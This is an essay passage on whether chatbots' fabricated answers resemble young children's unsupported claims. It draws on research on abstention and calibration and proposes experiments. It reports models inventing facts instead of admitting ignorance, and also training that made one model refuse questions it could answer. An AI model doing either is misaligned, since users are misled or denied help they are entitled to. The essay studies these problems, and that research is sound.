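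In the same study, the chatbots were asked four questions in both English and Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, and 14% of the English attempts and 32% of the Spanish ones ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer. The voting rules were the same in both languages, so the higher rate in Spanish is probably not a sign that the chatbots were better at noticing what they didn't know.

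## Does the comparison with children hold?

Nobody seems to have set out in full the argument that language models are like young children who haven't yet learned restraint. Several writers have made remarks that point towards it, though most of them had students in mind rather than five-year-olds. This version is a reconstruction from those scattered remarks and the research on children:

1. Children speak fluently years before they stop making unsupported claims.
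2. So fluency and restraint are separate skills, and restraint needs feedback of its own.
3. Language models get an enormous amount of training in fluency and little in restraint.
4. Models resemble children in the respects that matter.

The *weak conclusion* is that we should expect models to invent answers at this stage, and that this doesn't show they can't become truthful. The *strong conclusion* is that sustained training of the kind children get will stop models from inventing answers. The strong conclusion requires models to resemble children much more closely, because lessons that work for one learner may not work for another, even if both can improve.

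### Advocates and critics

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compare models with students who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. They add that people learn the value of expressing uncertainty outside school, "in the school of hard knocks", while developers judge models mainly by exams that penalise it. This remark comes close to the third premise, but they make it in passing and offer no evidence. In the main text of the *Nature* version, they omit it and say only that people guess more in exams than in ordinary life.

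Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that at school he guessed on multiple-choice questions but never made up a name for a short-answer question, although he would have lost nothing by it. About one American in 10,000 is called John Smith, so writing "John Smith" every time might have earned him one extra point in his whole school career. He thinks shame stops most students from doing this. Models make the same guesses without shame, and Alexander thinks such guessing is too natural to be evidence that a machine is mindless, which is roughly the weak conclusion.

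Very little shame would be enough to stop a wild invention. A guess with probability *p* of being right is worth making only if a wrong answer loses less than *p*/(1 − *p*) points. For "John Smith", any embarrassment worse than losing 1/9,999 of a point makes a blank the better choice. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, the embarrassment would have to be worse than losing a whole point. Shame should therefore stop wild inventions long before it stops ordinary guesses, which is how Alexander behaved.

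But a lack of shame can't be the only problem with models. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested guessed too often even when told that declining to answer would earn 75% or 90% credit, though an incentive stated in the instructions may have less effect than one used in training.

Alexander also writes that training doesn't punish wrong guesses, which is true of rewards that count only right answers. But pretraining heavily penalizes a model for giving the actual next word a low probability. For an unknown birthday, the model does best by spreading its probability over all the dates, and it states one only because the software then picks a date to print. A five-year-old who names a toy seems to have a particular answer in mind and to believe they know it, whereas a model that has only been pretrained may not give any one answer a higher probability than the others.

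Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that confabulations are "exactly what people do". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, replies that people rarely make things up wholesale. ChatGPT once claimed that Marcus had a pet chicken named Henrietta. He suspects it had confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. He says he has never met a person who made up anything so outlandish except as a joke.

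Preschoolers resemble the chatbot more than the adults Marcus has met do. Some preschoolers told detailed stories about events that had never happened, and children that age typically mix up where two pieces of information came from. But those children had spent weeks picturing the events because an adult asked them to, while a chatbot may make up a story after just one question.

Marcus's more important point is that the same error can have many causes, so we can infer little about the remedy from similar behaviour. In *Humans versus Machines*, he adds that human mistakes do not fix the machine's. He is surely right, since children's mistakes in arithmetic are no reason to keep a faulty calculator. The weak conclusion still holds, though, because it explains the machine's errors without excusing them.

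Probes can often separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and models with a search tool can check some of their claims, so Marcus goes too far when he says that models don't know truth from falsehood and never check their work. He also doesn't object to using childhood as a guide for AI. In his reply to Hinton, he quotes a passage from his 2019 book with Ernest Davis that calls for a system that learns "like a child" from the world and from other people.

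Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, object to describing these errors in words taken from the human mind. They give three ways in which a metaphor can fail:

- The two things aren't similar enough, as in "snakes are just big worms".
- Nobody has shown which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other, as in "mathematics is poetry".
- The thing used for comparison is itself unclear, as in "life is hell".

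They think "hallucination" fails in all three ways, and that "confabulation" fails partly because researchers use it for too many different things. They mention young children among the healthy people who confabulate, but don't ask whether models resemble them. They prefer to call a chatbot's mistakes "inaccurate" or "wrong".

The comparison with children can meet some of these demands, because it is possible to say what corresponds to what:

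| In children | Nearest counterpart in models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Years of listening and talking | Pretraining on text | Far more words, but no conversation |
| Approval and correction from adults | Examples and rewards in post-training | Thousands of corrections in a day |
| Taking an answer that comes easily to mind for knowledge | Answering because a name is familiar | The causes may be unrelated |
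| Living with the results of what one said | Rewards, in part | A user's trouble doesn't reach the model |
| Growth of the frontal lobes | None, unless larger models count | Developers choose a model's size |

The comparison holds fairly well in the upper rows of the table but badly in the lower ones. If children avoid unsupported claims mainly because of consequences and brain growth, the comparison is weakest on the points that the strong conclusion most depends on.

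### Whether restraint is a separate skill

Children speak fluently long before they reliably admit ignorance, but this gap appears only for some kinds of question. In the hiding game, young children admitted ignorance when they had seen no toys, but usually not when they had seen two. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise declined to answer a question about a little-known researcher but gave an unsupported answer about a famous one. Both the children and the model show some restraint, so narrowing the premise makes them look more alike.

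However, the next step of the argument doesn't follow. One ability can appear after another without depending on separate feedback. Children get their adult teeth years after they learn to talk, without needing any correction. Restraint might also come with age, or as children learn more.

There is direct evidence that the two skills are separable in models. Depending on the reward, Wei and colleagues' small model declined either none of the factual questions or nearly half of them, though it could write good English in both cases. Greater ability doesn't reliably bring restraint either, since larger models did little better than smaller ones in Kirichenko's tests of abstention. This premise therefore holds for models even if it turns out to be false for children.

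Researchers could test whether children need feedback by having randomly chosen parents of two-year-olds make a habit of asking "How do you know?" after both right and wrong answers. Other parents would spend the same amount of time reading with their children. If children in the first group admitted ignorance in the hiding game at four instead of six, most of the usual delay would come from poor feedback. If both groups improved at six, maturation would be the likelier cause.

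Such a study would take years. A quicker one could compare children born a few days apart who, in many countries, start school a year apart because their birthdays fall on either side of a cut-off date. Any difference between them would have to come from the extra year of school, not from age. But that year could make children more or less likely to make unsupported claims for reasons unrelated to brain growth, because teachers also ask many questions that reward a lucky guess.

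### The restraint in adult writing

Children hear much less language than models read. In their first years, they hear at most a few thousand words a day (*Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, 2026). At 5,000 a day, a child would have heard about nine million words by her fifth birthday. According to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), large models such as Llama train on about 10 trillion words, roughly a million times as many.

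Most of those words come from adults, who often show restraint. Historians write that a date of birth is unknown, and doctors write that they can't be sure without another test. One could therefore object that the third premise is false, because models get far more training in restraint than any child does.

The best reply is that these passages show when the *writer* lacked an answer. A model that reads "the cause is unknown" learns something about the cause or the writer, but nothing about gaps in its own knowledge. Children have the same difficulty when they hear an adult say "I don't know". People also seldom write that they don't know something, such as when a neighbour was born.

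Kalai and colleagues' analysis shows that developers couldn't prevent most hallucinations by removing errors from the training text and including plenty of abstentions. A model would learn from such text how often people say "unknown", but not when it should say so itself. Suppose that 40% of the answers in the text to "When was she born?" are "unknown" and the other 60% give the right date. After pretraining, a calibrated model that has to answer the question about someone new will say "unknown" about 40% of the time. The rest of the time it will give a date, which will nearly always be wrong.

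Some of the training that models get works against restraint, as rewarding only right answers did with Wei's model, and more training of that kind would make the problem worse. Children can have the same problem when adults approve of lucky guesses. The premise still needs correcting, because it suggests that models merely get too little training in restraint.

An experiment could measure how much the restraint in adult writing contributes. Researchers would add passages about thousands of invented people to the training text, so that they knew exactly which facts a model had never seen. They would then pretrain three small models:

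- One reads the text as it stands.
- Another reads the same text with every admission of ignorance removed.
- A third reads the ordinary text plus questions about facts missing from its training, each answered with "I don't know".

All three models would go through the same post-training and answer questions about new invented people. If removing the admissions made no difference, adult examples would contribute little and the premise would stand. If only the third model learned to decline at the right times, this would support the idea that examples must match what the learner doesn't know, as Kang and colleagues found with fine-tuning.

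### Living with what one has said

A child who wrongly tells her brother that there are biscuits in the tin may soon have to deal with his disappointment, but a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline gets no feedback when she misses it.

In a passage from his *Atlantic* essay *Words Without Consequence* (2026), quoted by MIT News, Deb Roy argues that disapproval, legal penalties and loss of reputation can tie speech to its consequences only if the speaker is a continuing agent whose own future may get worse because of what they said. He thinks language models have no such agent. If he is right, models can't learn by suffering the consequences of what they say.

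Training does supply part of what is missing, because a penalty for what the model says changes how it behaves later. However, the penalty usually comes from a checker with an answer key, not from someone who relied on the claim. Once the model is in use, a complaint may produce an apology, but it doesn't by itself change the model that answers the next user.

Roy's contrast is also stronger for adults than for small children. A four-year-old suffers little for most of her mistaken claims, because other people take care of her and don't rely on what she says. As she grows up, the consequences become more serious and she becomes more careful. This fits the hard-knocks explanation, but it fits brain growth equally well.

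Developers could test whether consequences teach a model anything that an ordinary penalty doesn't. According to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, children learn language partly from whether they succeed in communicating, and researchers have hardly tried training models through this kind of interaction. The paper is about how children learn language from so few words, but its idea could also apply to teaching models not to make unsupported claims.

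In one version, a model would answer questions from a second model that had to act on the replies, for example by planning a journey in a simulated city. The first model's reward would depend on how the journey went. The second model could also stop consulting a source that had misled it, which would give the first something like a reputation. A control model would get the same average penalty for errors from an ordinary checker. If the first model and the control made unsupported claims equally often on new subjects, consequences would have no more effect than any other penalty, and Roy's point would matter less for training than it seems to. If the first model made fewer, developers would have a reason to make training more like the way children learn.

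Small children and chatbots also differ in how much harm their inventions do. A toddler asked how an obscure biography describes its subject's schooldays might say she doesn't know, look blank or make something up, but nobody would put her answer in an essay. A model can produce a paragraph that reads as if it were based on the book. Pantsar and Fabry point out that people normally assume whoever they are talking to is trying to tell the truth, and that a chatbot's apologies strengthen this impression. In that respect, the comparison makes models' inventions seem less harmful than they are, because we can wait for a child to grow out of guessing while nobody relies on her answers.

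### Brain growth and fast training

If children become more careful mainly because their frontal lobes mature, and not because they are corrected, the strong conclusion loses its support. Their progress would give us no reason to expect correction to stop models from making unsupported claims. Larger models have not been much better at abstaining, which weakens any comparison between a larger model and a more mature brain.

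This would also make the weak conclusion less secure. A critic could excuse a five-year-old's guesses because she will outgrow them as her brain matures, whereas a model has no such process. Answering that objection requires evidence from models. Researchers have trained them to replace many wrong answers with "I don't know" while losing only a modest number of right ones, which shows that the habit of guessing can be changed and leaves little need for the comparison with children.

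The difference in speed may be less damaging to the comparison than it looks, because hours are a poor measure of how much correction a learner gets. Children take years, whereas the AI agents in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner trained a small model for about half an hour at a time. But Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions to teach a model to state its confidence, and a child whose parents checked ten of her claims every day would need about five and a half years to have that many checked. If the number of corrections is what matters, a day of training could be equivalent to much of a childhood.

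Three- to five-year-olds improved after only 20 minutes with the fox puppet, which is a problem for this reply. Children can evidently pick up the rule quickly, but they seem to need longer to apply it unprompted to questions unlike the ones they practised on. Models also have some trouble with this. Training on trivia made one model more cautious with other kinds of question, but it then refused to answer more of the ones it could answer. Children and models may both learn to say "I don't know" quickly but take longer to learn when to say it. The evidence comes from very different tasks, so I would not put much weight on the resemblance.

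To test the strong conclusion, an experiment would have to check whether sustained training matters. Researchers could give one model all its training in restraint at once, and spread the same number of examples through another model's post-training. Both models would then go through a long period of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, with rewards only for right answers, before being tested on unanswerable questions about subjects they had not practised. If the first model kept its restraint, models would not need anything like a childhood. The strong conclusion would gain some support if only the second model did.

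### How far growing up goes

Adults still guess. When Waterman and colleagues asked adults about details a story had left out, just over a fifth answered yes or no. Adults also overestimate how well they understand zippers. The kind of training children get therefore doesn't make them truthful adults, and it would be strange to expect it to make models more truthful than people.

A defender could aim more modestly for models that are about as careful as a sensible adult. That would be useful but may not be enough. Millions of people can ask one model the same question, so a mistake that would mislead a few friends if an adult made it can mislead a great many users. Marcus also argues that the aim should be machines that reason reliably, not copies of people. We trust encyclopedias more than most adults because editors check them, and maturity is no substitute for that checking.

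It is also unclear how far models are from the adult standard, because researchers have mostly given people and models different tests. Waterman's stories would make a fair test for both. Children, adults and models could hear or read the same story about a day at the beach, then answer the same questions, half of them about things the story never mentioned. Researchers would count how many unanswerable questions each group attempted and how many answerable ones it declined.

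Models might do very well with the story in front of them, but that would test reading more than memory. A harder test would put the story in a model's training text and ask about it later, as an interviewer might question a child again after a week. If models then guessed much more often on yes-or-no questions than on open ones, they would share a pattern with children that the usual benchmarks don't measure.

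### Whether the statistical theory is enough

The theory of Kalai and colleagues explains why pretraining produces invented facts and relates their number to how many facts appear only once in the training text. The comparison with children offers no such estimate. The theory also leads to the weak conclusion without psychology, so the comparison does little more than illustrate that conclusion. In their post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

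But the theorem concerns models fitted to text, and it doesn't predict which questions a finished chatbot will answer with made-up claims or how to prevent this. Research on children suggests some things to try. Six-year-olds said "I don't know" more appropriately when they were told that the interviewer hadn't seen the event, so a developer could tell a model that the user can't check the answer. Children also guessed less after describing everything they remembered, so a developer could have the model write down what it can about a subject before giving it the question.

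A positive result would need careful interpretation. A model might become more hesitant after such a reminder simply because people in its training text do, and it might then decline questions it could answer correctly as well as those it couldn't. Researchers would therefore have to include answerable questions and check whether the model's refusals matched its internal signs of ignorance more closely than before. If the match improved, the comparison with children would have produced a useful method that the statistical theory doesn't supply. If the model only refused more often, the reminder would have made it imitate cautious people without making its refusals more accurate.
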